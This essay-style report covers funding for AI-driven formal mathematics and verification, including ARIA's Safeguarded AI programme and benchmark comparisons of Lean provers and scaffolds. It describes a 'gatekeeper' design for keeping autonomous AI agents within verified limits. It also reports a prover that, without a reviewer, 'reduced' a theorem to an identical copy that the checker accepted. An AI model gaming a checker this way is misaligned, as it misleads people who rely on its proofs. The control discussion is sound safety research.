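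*Torsion subgroups of elliptic curves in Lean*, a 2026 talk, describes a calculation where the data could help. It requires the factors of a number that may be enormous. Lean could find them slowly by trial division, but checking factors taken from the LMFDB is much easier. The talk also reports that one person working with ChatGPT and Claude Code formalised a related theorem in a day. At that speed, AI systems could soon write many of the missing definitions. The stored results should keep their value for longer, because they took thousands of years of processor time to compute.

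### Datasets that AI may overtake

The grant for Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London funds the creation of training data. Four postgraduate researchers will spend two years translating the statements of hundreds of theorems from recent journals into Lean, without necessarily proving them. Jasutan wrote in the grant announcement that existing tools could prove only school-level mathematics by themselves, but tools soon went further. According to a timeline in Lean FRO's *About*, Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine open problems in May 2026, and Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that September. Buzzard had been leading a human project to formalise the same theorem since 2023.

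The two years end around late 2027, so the finished dataset probably won't help much to teach models to write research-level Lean. It may still be a good test of whether a model's formal statements mean the same as the originals.

Numina found that formal data also need upkeep, because some old proofs have to be repaired before they work with a current library. Jia Li, who works on the project, explained in Rute's thread that Numina had frozen its version of Lean because updating would break about 10 per cent of its existing material. Contributors then couldn't use theorems added to Mathlib later, such as the irrationality of pi.

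### Whether the work would have happened anyway

The AI for Math Fund says it supports projects "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario". Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* also claims that no single academic or industry laboratory has the incentive to do them. Both statements describe how the fund chooses projects. Even if they are correct, the grants might save little time, because a project that nobody would have started this year might have found a sponsor next year.

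For datasets, the claim looks doubtful. Google DeepMind started a public collection of formal statements of open mathematical conjectures in August 2025, a month before the fund announced its first awards. Its contents differ from Buzzard's, but it shows that a company will pay for expert-level statements and publish them. Fortune (2026) reported that Axiom, which develops AI provers, is building a library of formal economics called EconLib. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026) presents a library that thousands of AI agents produced from 26 textbooks. The library has 500,000 lines, about a quarter of Mathlib's length in 2025. Producing formal mathematics in large volumes no longer requires a donor.

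The case is better for reviewing, because a company gains little from improving strangers' contributions to a library that its competitors also use. The commenter thequantummilkman worries that Lean start-ups will prefer private libraries where they can claim full credit. But before Gerko's gift, the Lean FRO had planned a better process for handling pull requests in its second year, along with repairs that would let Mathlib grow to ten million lines. It also had support from the Sloan and Simons foundations. The most plausible effect of Gerko's $5 million is that Mathlib got full-time reviewers earlier, and more of them, than it would have from these other sources.

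AI companies' results at the International Mathematical Olympiad are good evidence that a shared library is useful to them, but no evidence that the recent grants made it useful sooner. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in July 2024 using Lean and Mathlib, five months before the AI for Math Fund existed. Systems from the start-up Harmonic and from ByteDance won Olympiad medals with Lean in July 2025, the month of Gerko's gift.

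Public announcements give the dates of a gift, the job advertisements that followed and the first workshop, but they can't show when someone else would have paid for the same thing. For instance, Amazon and Harmonic both gave money to the Lean FRO in 2026. Gerko's gift may have encouraged them by showing that the organisation could use large sums well, or they may have been planning to give anyway. If they were, some of what he paid for would have arrived within a year or so without his gift.

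### Grants beside commercial money

Pramaana Labs, a start-up that sells Lean-based verification, launched publicly in June 2026 with $27 million from a single investor, according to Lean FRO's timeline. That is more than five times the size of Gerko's gift to Mathlib and more than half of the AI for Math Fund's total over three announcements. Harmonic, Axiom and the large AI companies are also working on provers, so commercial spending on them almost certainly far exceeds the philanthropic money.

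A grant for another general prover would therefore add little and might not save any time. Donors have more influence over shared resources that every company uses but none has much reason to maintain, such as Mathlib's review queue, links between databases, and independent proof checkers. Amazon's gift suggests that even these can attract commercial support once a company's products depend on them.

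Grants are also slow compared with AI progress. The first awards came nine months after the AI for Math Fund's launch, and projects in the second round can run for 12 to 24 months. If the first-round projects take equally long, they will finish between 21 and 33 months after the launch. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it would double five to eight times in that period. The Lean FRO has stopped making yearly plans because its field changes too quickly, and has decided against building a debugger for now because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. Renaissance Philanthropy has added seed grants of up to $100,000 with rolling applications, so small projects no longer have to wait for the next round.

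## A state programme that changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had the same problem with a much larger grant. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for specialised AI, nearly a third of the programme's budget, because the people in charge expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities.

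### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and directed it until 2026. His original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to use frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets an autonomous agent act only within limits people have agreed for a particular job. Some copies of a frontier model would help experts describe the job mathematically and search for safety proofs. Developers would train another copy into a controller that was easy to verify. A backup controller, with worse performance but stronger guarantees, would take over whenever the main one failed its safety check.

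Each of the programme's three parts answered an objection that Dalrymple expected. The applications were to be in cyber-physical systems, where software interacts with physical processes.

| Part | Objection | Plan in 2024 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A common language for models, specifications and proofs, with software that non-mathematicians can use | ARIA expanded it with the £18 million |
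| Machine learning | A provably safe controller could not compete with ordinary AI | One secure organisation to train models for world modelling and proof | ARIA cancelled it |
| Applications | Businesses would use mainstream AI anyway | Working products in areas such as power grids and supply chains | ARIA dropped the second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and companies believed about timing. He used a simplified game-theoretic model in which they choose whether to confine superhuman AI to systems with safety guarantees. He assumed they currently expect the research to take 30 years and to yield only 3 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. On those figures, nobody wants to cooperate. If a successful programme changed their expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, cooperation would become a rational choice.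 The figures are assumptions, but they show how much the plan depended on international agreement.

### The cancelled award

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the £18 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) required the winner to be a non-profit based in the United Kingdom, with a board whose only mission was to serve humanity and with security strong enough to prevent leaks of its models. The winner also needed at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

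In an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no winner. They were Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive. The deadline was 1 October, so they probably made the decision in September.

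He explained that "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to four or five models in a row, so one surprising release does not explain the change.

Such an award can quickly lose its value if general-purpose models improve faster. Suppose, using invented dates, that the new organisation would produce useful models in January 2027 and general-purpose models would match them in July 2028. The £18 million award would then bring the capability forward by 18 months. If general-purpose models instead catch up in March 2027, the award brings it forward by only two months, even if the organisation's work is just as good.

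Later evidence fits the forecast, at least for software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The cancelled organisation's work would have been broader. It included training AI models to extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, build a mathematical model from them, and bound the probability that a controller would cause harm. The zlib proof is only weak evidence that general-purpose models will soon do all of this.

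### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA had started on the applications in late 2024. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists an initial budget of £5.4 million for gathering requirements and data. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A second phase was meant to turn two to four application areas into deployable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. ARIA dropped that phase in the first half of 2026 but let the existing projects finish.

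ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a different reason from the one Dalrymple gave for the £18 million award. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI. Customers would get a narrow product with a guarantee, such as a controller for a power grid, instead of direct access to a general-purpose model. This plan depended on developers not making high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that they were doing so. A guaranteed grid controller doesn't contain a model that anyone can already use. Verified software can still make the grid harder for that model's users to attack, so ARIA had a reason to move towards cybersecurity.

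Dalrymple was already leaning that way in November 2025. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data they once sent over dedicated wires. He also thought that shorter timelines meant results were needed earlier, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

By the end of April 2026 he had become an adviser and Ammann had taken over as director. He had been in charge for almost three years, including the preparation before launch (ARIA, 2026). Ammann set out the new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May. It moved the £18 million into tooling, a change she attributed to the pace of AI progress. She also wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

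That month ARIA offered £20 million for verified cybersecurity software. Under the terms in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), three to six "blue" teams would receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software and prove its main security properties. The software could be, for example, a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to control remote machines. An independent "red" team would attack the software.

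The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA can therefore set harder targets as models improve, whereas the cancelled award would have run for two years. ARIA's guidance on computing costs also reflects the change in approach. It expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle on average, so a team that completed seven cycles could spend £1.4 million on computing, between 40 and 56 per cent of its award. Much of that will probably pay for running AI that other organisations have trained.

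The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. That month, Innovate UK Business Connect, a government-backed innovation network, was still inviting blue teams to apply by 31 October in a notice titled *ARIA*. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". Some may have started without an announcement, but there were no public results to judge the new approach by. All projects must end by November 2027, so a team that starts in January will have 11 months at most.

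### What the new toolkit would do

Today's proof software is designed for people, who mostly write text files. Ammann wants to rebuild it for large numbers of AI agents working on the same model at once, with proofs that may be orders of magnitude larger than any so far. The central idea is a database that stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects and can reject any change that lacks a valid proof.

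In the earlier heated tank example, the heater comes on below 97 degrees, adds at most 2 degrees a minute and must never take the liquid above 100. If an agent wants to raise the switch-on reading from 97 to 98, it can supply a proof that the liquid would still stay below 100 after a minute of heating, and the database accepts the change. If the agent asks for 99, the liquid could reach almost 101, so no valid proof exists and the database rejects the change.

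Now suppose two agents work on separate copies. One raises the switch-on reading to 98. The other keeps it at 97 but installs a stronger heater, which adds up to 3 degrees a minute. Either change alone keeps the liquid below 100, but together they are unsafe, because a reading just under 98 could be followed by a temperature just under 101. An ordinary text-merging tool might combine the changes without warning, because they affect different lines. Ammann's design would report that the combination breaks the 100-degree limit.

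Separate copies let agents continue without waiting for one another or for the network, but their proofs still need checking. If 1,000 agents each submit a proof every minute and each check takes a second, the work would keep about 17 checkers busy. Ammann therefore wants checking to run in parallel, close to the AI that generates the proofs. Checking should also be incremental, so that adding a new fact doesn't mean checking the whole database again.

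Some systems, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, may be too complicated for a conventional proof. For these, an AI system could search for a certificate that makes the safety claim quick to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. If the number keeps falling as the system runs, the system must settle down. The database would store certificates with the models they apply to, and when a certificate failed, the database would return a counterexample for the next search.

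People would still have to decide whether the specification is right. For example, the tank's limit allows a controller that never turns the heater on. An auditing tool should show this case to the engineer, who could then add a minimum temperature. It should also point out hidden assumptions, such as the absence of other heat sources. Ammann thinks this auditing is becoming more important because, once machines check the proofs, what people still have to trust is largely the specifications and assumptions.

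All this depends on a common mathematical language for software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the foundation of SQL databases. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, several of the theory projects had finished by September 2026 and others were continuing, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Under the schedule of June 2025, the theorists were to hand over a full specification of the language that September, and the software developers were to finish in August or September 2027.

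### Why tools might outlast models

The main reason to expect tools such as proof databases to keep their value is that they can work with the next general-purpose model, whereas a specialised prover competes with it. Even when better models find proofs faster, people will still need a small checker they trust. That need may grow, because ARIA expects AI-driven proof search to find any flaws in the checkers themselves. Faster proof search also leaves people with more material to store, combine and audit.

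Dalrymple also argued to ARIA that because the toolkit will be open source, AI companies can train models on it, and that the tools will become more valuable as models get better at using them. In terms of the earlier timing model, ARIA stopped paying to make models capable enough sooner and put the money into being ready for them.

People will very probably still need checkers, shared databases and auditing tools in 2028, but it is much less certain that they will use ARIA's.

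AI can write tools too. Ammann himself cites Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence of rapid progress. It rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it will grow sixteenfold between the new thesis and September 2027. By then, a company might be able to build a proof database to suit its own agents in a few days.

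Adoption would be harder to reproduce than code. A regulator who has learned to audit specifications in one format has a reason to keep using it, and so does a power company that has recorded its engineers' assumptions in that format. As Ammann puts it, a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". The tools are therefore more likely to last if they gain committed users early.

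The cancellation made this harder because ARIA lost both the toolkit's first major user and its future maintainer. Under the June 2025 schedule, the new machine-learning organisation was to approve the initial requirements for the tools and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. Ammann lists maintenance among the questions she has yet to settle. The cybersecurity teams could become early users, but she has invited them in her letter to use whatever AI and tools they can get. If a team verified an SSH server without ARIA's toolkit, its success would not be evidence that the toolkit helped. Experiments that give the same model different tools test the argument more directly.

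### How far to trust the decision

Dalrymple's testimony deserves some weight because it went against his own plan. He had argued for this specialised training since 2024, had the money for it, and gave it up. ARIA makes such reversals easier than many funders do, since it expects its directors to cut projects that aren't working. Even so, his testimony is direct evidence that an informed funder came to expect specialised AI to speed up research much less beyond what would have happened anyway.

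A few people made the decision on their own judgement, before they had all the applications. METR's chart, the only measurement Dalrymple mentioned, covers software work in general, not the modelling of power grids. "Soon" is also too vague to tell from it how many months the award would have gained.

Other factors may have contributed. For a two-year project, a new non-profit would have had to recruit leading researchers, secure its models and raise outside money. Dalrymple attributed the likely lack of a winner to the falling value of the work, but these requirements may also have discouraged good applicants. Fading hopes of international agreement would also have weakened the case for the organisation, even if AI had progressed no faster than expected. AI progress remains the best-supported explanation, because it is the only one Ammann connects with the £18 million.

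Faster progress in proof search didn't bring the whole agenda closer within this programme. ARIA had planned guaranteed products for physical systems by the end of 2027, but it cancelled the phase that would have built them. Verified network software is useful, but building it mostly avoids the difficult job of modelling the physical world. Proof-writing also improved because of the same general progress that made Dalrymple expect AI to change society sooner, so the improvement isn't evidence that provable safety advanced faster than general AI.

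ARIA had asked applicants for much of the missing evidence. They were to propose metrics for each of the organisation's four technical objectives, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, and predict the scores over two years, allowing for general AI progress. Neither Dalrymple's interview nor Ammann's thesis reports any such figures. If the teams that ARIA paid to prepare proposals chose metrics, ARIA could still test each new general-purpose model against them. Suppose a team predicted that its system would build correct models of 70 per cent of a set of small power networks by December 2027. If a general-purpose model reached 70 per cent in early 2027, the award would probably have gained little on that task. If the best general-purpose model were still at 30 per cent when the programme ended, Dalrymple's forecast would have been too optimistic for that part of the work.

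## Experiments with specialised provers, general models and shared tools

ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because David Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to catch up with specialised ones. In formal mathematics, general models mostly have caught up, and published results let us estimate how long that took. A second group of experiments gives the same model different tools, which helps separate the tools' value from the model's.

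### How specialised provers learned

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024. It learned by reinforcement learning, with Lean scoring its attempted proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

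A system that learns this way needs a huge supply of problems. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's developers used autoformalisation to produce 80 million formal statements for it to practise on. That is about 280 times the number of theorems in Mathlib in July 2026. Practice problems don't need the careful definitions and general versions that Mathlib's reviewers require, so a company could produce them in bulk without waiting for Mathlib to grow.

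AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof also scored 56 per cent on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Lean problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open prover, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), in April of that year. According to Requena and colleagues, the developers broke hard theorems into smaller goals and turned the successful proofs of those goals into worked reasoning for further training. The prover solved 47 PutnamBench problems, or 7 per cent, with 1,024 attempts at each. It was also tested on FATE, a set of algebra problems from outside competitions, in three levels of difficulty. With 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 63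 per cent of the easiest level, 3 per cent of the middle level and none of the hardest.

Later systems are harder to classify. Hilbert and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, for example, both use a general-purpose model to plan and a specialised prover to write the Lean proofs. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 581 PutnamBench problems, with up to ten days on a data-centre chip for each one.

### What a scaffold adds to a general-purpose model

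General-purpose models are very bad at writing a long Lean proof in one go. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, and it solved none. The same model solved all 12 with their LEAP scaffold, which first appeared in June 2026.

They also tested several systems on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had translated by hand. They ran Aristotle and each scaffolded system in the table twice on every problem.

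| System | Model that writes the proofs | Problems solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold, 128 attempts | Goedel-Prover-V2 (specialised) | 3 |
| No scaffold, 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |
| Hilbert | Goedel-Prover-V2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan | 13 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
| Aristotle | Harmonic's specialised system | 29 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 |
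| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 |

Kung and colleagues summarise this as a rise from under 10 per cent to 70 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for Aristotle. In their own results, the unaided model did slightly better than that summary suggests, solving seven of 60 problems (12 per cent), but the improvement is still very large.

With Gemini as the main model, the Numina-Lean-Agent scaffold scored 20 and LEAP scored 42. Numina-Lean-Agent scored 36 when Claude replaced Gemini, so the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model on these problems. The comparison probably favours LEAP somewhat, because LEAP's developers also built the benchmark and had to adapt Numina-Lean-Agent, which was designed around Claude, to run on Gemini.

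LEAP breaks a theorem into smaller results, called lemmas, and stores the ones it has proved in a memory shared between plans. Suppose one plan for a theorem needs lemmas A and B, and another needs B and C. If LEAP proves B but gets stuck on A, it can switch to the second plan and only has to prove C. Without the shared memory, it would have to prove B again. When Kung and colleagues removed the shared memory, the score fell from 42 to 34. They also removed a reviewer, a model that rejects plans that don't make the problem easier, and LEAP then failed eight times on the hardest Putnam problem. In one of those failures, it "reduced" a statement to an identical copy of itself, which Lean accepted because the copy implies the original.

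General-purpose models also made better use of Lean's error messages than specialised provers did. On the easier half of the benchmark, Gemini solved six of 30 problems with 128 independent attempts, but 11 with a single attempt that it could revise up to 20 times. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved three with independent attempts and two with revisions. This may be the main reason general-purpose models overtook specialised ones, since a prover trained to write proofs doesn't necessarily learn to revise them in response to error messages.

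#### Putting a coding agent to work in Lean

The system in *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) was even less specialised for mathematics. It consisted of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.5 and connected to Lean and search tools. In January 2026 the team reported that it had solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. Most problems had a budget of about $50, but one had about $300 and the hardest about $1,000.

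The agent solved four problems when it was connected to Lean but had no tool for first writing a proof in ordinary mathematics. It solved 11 with such a tool, in which one copy of Gemini 3 Pro wrote a proof and another checked it. For the last problem, Liu and colleagues gave the central lemma to a separate agent so that the long history of failed attempts wouldn't distract it. The problem still took 34 hours.

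An ordinary proof seems to help a model write a Lean proof only if the model can also revise its Lean code. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini a correct ordinary proof of each olympiad problem and asked it to write a Lean version without revising its code. Gemini solved no more problems than it had without the ordinary proofs, even with 128 attempts.

#### Taking the agent apart

Requena and colleagues built the simplest agent they could, AxProverBase, to find out which parts matter. They started with Claude Opus 4.5 alone and added one part at a time, testing each version on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems.

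Letting the model see Lean's errors and try again gave the largest gain, and adding memory gave the second largest. At first the agent saw only its previous attempt, so it tended to repeat older mistakes. It did better when it could see its last five attempts, and best when it kept its own short notes on what it had learned. With the notes, it proved about 7 per cent more theorems than with the five-attempt history and cost 20 per cent less. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web, added last, gave a smaller gain.

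The order in which the parts were added may understate the value of search, because the earlier parts had already removed some of the errors it would have prevented. The records of failed attempts show that search still helped. References to things that don't exist in Lean fell by 53 per cent between the version with error messages alone and the full agent, which left more attempts for the mathematics.

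The base model made a large difference too. Without a scaffold, all four models solved around 5 per cent of the problems in 20 attempts. Inside the agent, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. Out-of-date knowledge caused much of the trouble. Of the failed attempts, 56 per cent by Gemini 3 Flash and 33 per cent by Gemini 3 Pro included requests for files that Lean couldn't find, often because the models' knowledge came from an older version of Mathlib. For the two Claude models the figure was about 1 per cent or less.

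Counts of theorems don't capture this drawback of a fast-growing library. Each reorganisation of Mathlib makes some of what existing models have learned about it outdated. This affects specialised provers more, because somebody has to pay to retrain them, whereas AI companies update their general-purpose models anyway.

With more thinking time, AxProverBase solved 55 per cent of the full PutnamBench, and 98, 66 and 24 per cent of the three levels of FATE. It cost an average of $12.60 a problem across all the test sets, including failures.

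### How long specialised provers stayed ahead

We can only estimate how long specialised systems stayed ahead of general-purpose ones from dated results on the same problems, because nobody has run the two kinds side by side every month. The table pairs each specialised result with a later general-purpose result that came close to it or beat it.

| Problems | Specialised result | General-purpose result | Gap |
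|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | AlphaProof, 56% (announced July 2024, method published November 2025) | AxProverBase, 55%, February 2026 | 3 to 19 months |
| PutnamBench | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 47 problems, April 2025 | Ax-Prover, 91 problems, November 2025 | At most 7 months |
| Lean-IMO-Bench | Aristotle, 48% (olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025) | LEAP, 70%, June 2026 | At most 11 months |
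| Putnam 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, 11 of 12, December 2025 | Numina-Lean-Agent, 12 of 12, January 2026 | About 1 month |

Ax-Prover is an earlier agent built on a general-purpose model, and AxProverBase is its simpler successor. Two time gaps are upper limits because the general-purpose result was already well ahead of the specialised one when it appeared, so some general-purpose system may have matched the specialised result earlier.

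Specialised systems released in 2025 seem to have had a lead of between one and 11 months. AlphaProof's lead could have been as long as a year and a half. Its length is uncertain mainly because DeepMind announced the system 16 months before publishing the method, so it is unclear when AlphaProof could first have scored 56 per cent.

The one-month gap is the easiest to over-interpret, because it rests on a difference of one problem out of 12. On the whole of PutnamBench, Seed-Prover 1.5 was still far ahead of AxProverBase in February 2026, at 88 per cent to 55 per cent, and it also led on the two harder levels of FATE. Seed-Prover used much more computing power, so part of its lead came from spending more money.

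Compute budgets differ just as much elsewhere in the table. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had 1,024 attempts at each problem, while Ax-Prover had one attempt with about 100 uses of its tools. Requena and colleagues found that Hilbert needed roughly 100 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) to match AxProverBase's best PutnamBench score. Ranking the systems at equal compute could give quite a different order from ranking them by best score.

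Published solutions may also have contributed to some of the general-purpose results. PutnamBench problems go back to 1962, and AxProverBase could search the web. Its developers allowed this deliberately because they wanted to know whether the agent could write working Lean, not whether it could think of the argument. The Numina result is less likely to be affected, because Liu and colleagues switched off web search and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 before the December 2025 exam.

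Money spent on formal data may still have been useful, because datasets and training methods from specialised projects may have helped to train the general models that replaced them. AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, and a "general-purpose" model may have practised on a great deal of Lean. The short leads are clearer evidence against funding a prover that the funder then has to maintain separately. In 2025, such a prover would probably have kept its advantage for less than a year.

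### Library search and checker feedback

The most useful experiments for donors to shared tools keep the model the same and remove a tool. The largest so far is *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at Meta. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced textbooks, lecture notes and similar sources. Experts wrote each theorem in Lean, and the AI system could spend up to $200 trying to prove it. The researchers chose theorems that Mathlib doesn't yet cover, so a system usually had to build some missing theory first.

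The first experiment removed the tools and the chance to revise together. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 71 per cent with tools and 3 per cent in a single attempt without them. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 64 per cent to 1 per cent. The models had become much stronger since the early scaffolds, but they still depended almost completely on checking and revising their work.

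The researchers then ran a fixed set of 72 tasks with individual tools removed. The scratchpad runs short pieces of Lean code, and the build tool compiles the whole solution.

| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (three runs) | 36 to 38 | 43 to 44 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| No build tool | 24 | 39 |
| No scratchpad or build tool | 1 | 4 |
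| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Access to Lean's checker is essential, but a second way of reaching it adds much less. When GPT-5.6 Sol lost the build tool, it found a way to do the same thing through the scratchpad on 26 of the 72 tasks. Gemini was worse at this and solved about a third fewer tasks without the build tool. Losing the scratchpad barely changed Gemini's score, but the tasks it still solved cost about 1.8 times as much. A tool can therefore be worth paying for even if it only makes proofs cheaper.

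In the library search experiment, the researchers removed a search engine for Mathlib but left Mathlib itself in place. The models read the files instead, and GPT-5.6 Sol's typical number of file reads rose from about seven to 55. This suggests that capable models can find their way around Mathlib without a special index, but it gives no reason to think that Mathlib is unimportant. The result agrees with that of Requena and colleagues, who added tools instead of removing them and found a small gain from search.

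#### Does a bigger library help?

None of these experiments varied the library, but AutoformBench offers some indirect evidence of its effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, the most of the nine models tested. Its median solution was 300 lines of Lean, and 94 per cent of the proof code across all its solutions was supporting theory. The more code Astra wrote for a task, the fewer models tended to solve it (a correlation of −0.84). If Mathlib had already contained the supporting theory, many of these tasks would presumably have been short, and weaker models might have solved more of them.

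The correlation doesn't prove this. Some theorems would need long proofs and remain hard however good the library is. But sharing theory could save a lot of work when several results need the same foundations. Suppose ten theorems each take 300 lines, including the same 200 lines of supporting theory. Ten agents working separately write 3,000 lines. If one of them adds the theory to a library first, the total falls to 1,200. AutoformBench keeps every task in a separate workspace, so it can't measure this saving. As a next step, Arnal and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can notice that several results lack the same theory and build it once.

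The researchers also ran two models with and without the textbook that each theorem came from. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models had already learned the mathematics well, and in a few cases they followed the book's argument into a proof that was awkward to write in Lean. Collecting ordinary proofs to pair with formal statements therefore looks like a weak investment for standard material. The result could be different for unpublished material that no model has been trained on.

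#### Scaffolds that matter less to better models

Many models stopped early with most of their budget unspent, so the researchers made them continue. This almost free change raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 138 tasks to 179 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 141 to 180, but it did not improve Claude Opus 5's.

Some models also ran out of context, so the scaffold summarised the conversation and let them continue. DeepSeek solved 101 of its 180 tasks after at least one summary, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25 of its 201. Astra solved all 281 of its tasks without needing one.

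OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and Astra in September. A funder who had spent the summer improving how Sol summarised its work would have lost most of the benefit within two months, at least for users who could afford Astra. But Claude Opus 4.8 also didn't benefit from the summaries, even though it solved the fewest tasks of all nine models. A good scaffold may also stay useful for a long time with cheap models such as DeepSeek, which solved its tasks at about a fifth of the typical cost.

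### The same models in different languages

Comparing formal languages is another way to look for the effect of investment, because some have better tools and more material than others. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) compares languages on verified programming, where a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. In one comparison, nine models attempted a set of 157 tasks in both Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs.

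Every model did much better in Dafny than in Verus. GPT-5 solved 76 per cent of the tasks in Dafny and 31 per cent in Verus, and Claude Opus solved 73 and 26 per cent. Even when a task counted as solved if any of the nine models solved it, the figures were 87 and 47 per cent.

Years of work on Dafny may explain part of the gap, since Dafny is the older system and models have probably seen more Dafny proofs than Verus proofs. But a task can also become harder when it moves to another language. For example, a program that adds two whole numbers is easy to verify in Dafny, where whole numbers can be as large as necessary. A Rust program normally stores them in a fixed number of bits, so a Verus user must also prove that the sum will fit. Rust also has strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data. Verus scores could therefore be lower even if both languages had received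 equal investment.

Comparisons with Lean are weaker still, because the tasks differ as well as the languages. The same benchmark reports that GPT-5 solved 38 per cent of 4,006 programming tasks in Lean, while at least one model solved 97 per cent of 782 tasks in Dafny. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in the Dafny set, a model only has to complete the annotations that help the checker verify an existing program, not write the program.

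Dafny and Verus pass most of the detailed reasoning to an automatic solver, while a Lean user writes much more of the proof explicitly. This makes Lean proofs harder to produce but lets people state almost any mathematics. A language's score on small programs is therefore a poor guide to where donors should spend money on provable safety, which also needs models of physical systems.

Researchers could separate the effect of investment from that of difficulty by changing the investment within one language. They might write 200 general-purpose Verus lemmas about arithmetic in a fixed number of bits, then run the same models on the same tasks with and without them. If GPT-5 rose from 31 per cent to 50, the missing lemmas would explain a good part of the gap. If it stayed near 31, the gap would more likely be due to Rust itself or the models' unfamiliarity with Verus. Gemini did worse in Lean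 because it used out-of-date imports, which suggests that unfamiliarity can matter a great deal. More training could fix that without any new library.

### Large formalisations in 2026

Proof-writing systems have moved well beyond competition problems. Over less than two weeks of intermittent work, a mathematician, a Lean expert and Numina-Lean-Agent produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, the subject of a paper one of the team had just written. The agent found that a statement in the plan was false and corrected it before continuing. LEAP wrote over 5,000 lines to verify part of the solution to a problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, for which the ordinary argument runs to about 20 pages. LEAP also solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AlphaProof Nexus, which includes a specialised prover, had already solved. Because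 those nine were drawn from AlphaProof Nexus's successes, the result can't show which system would do better on a new set of problems.

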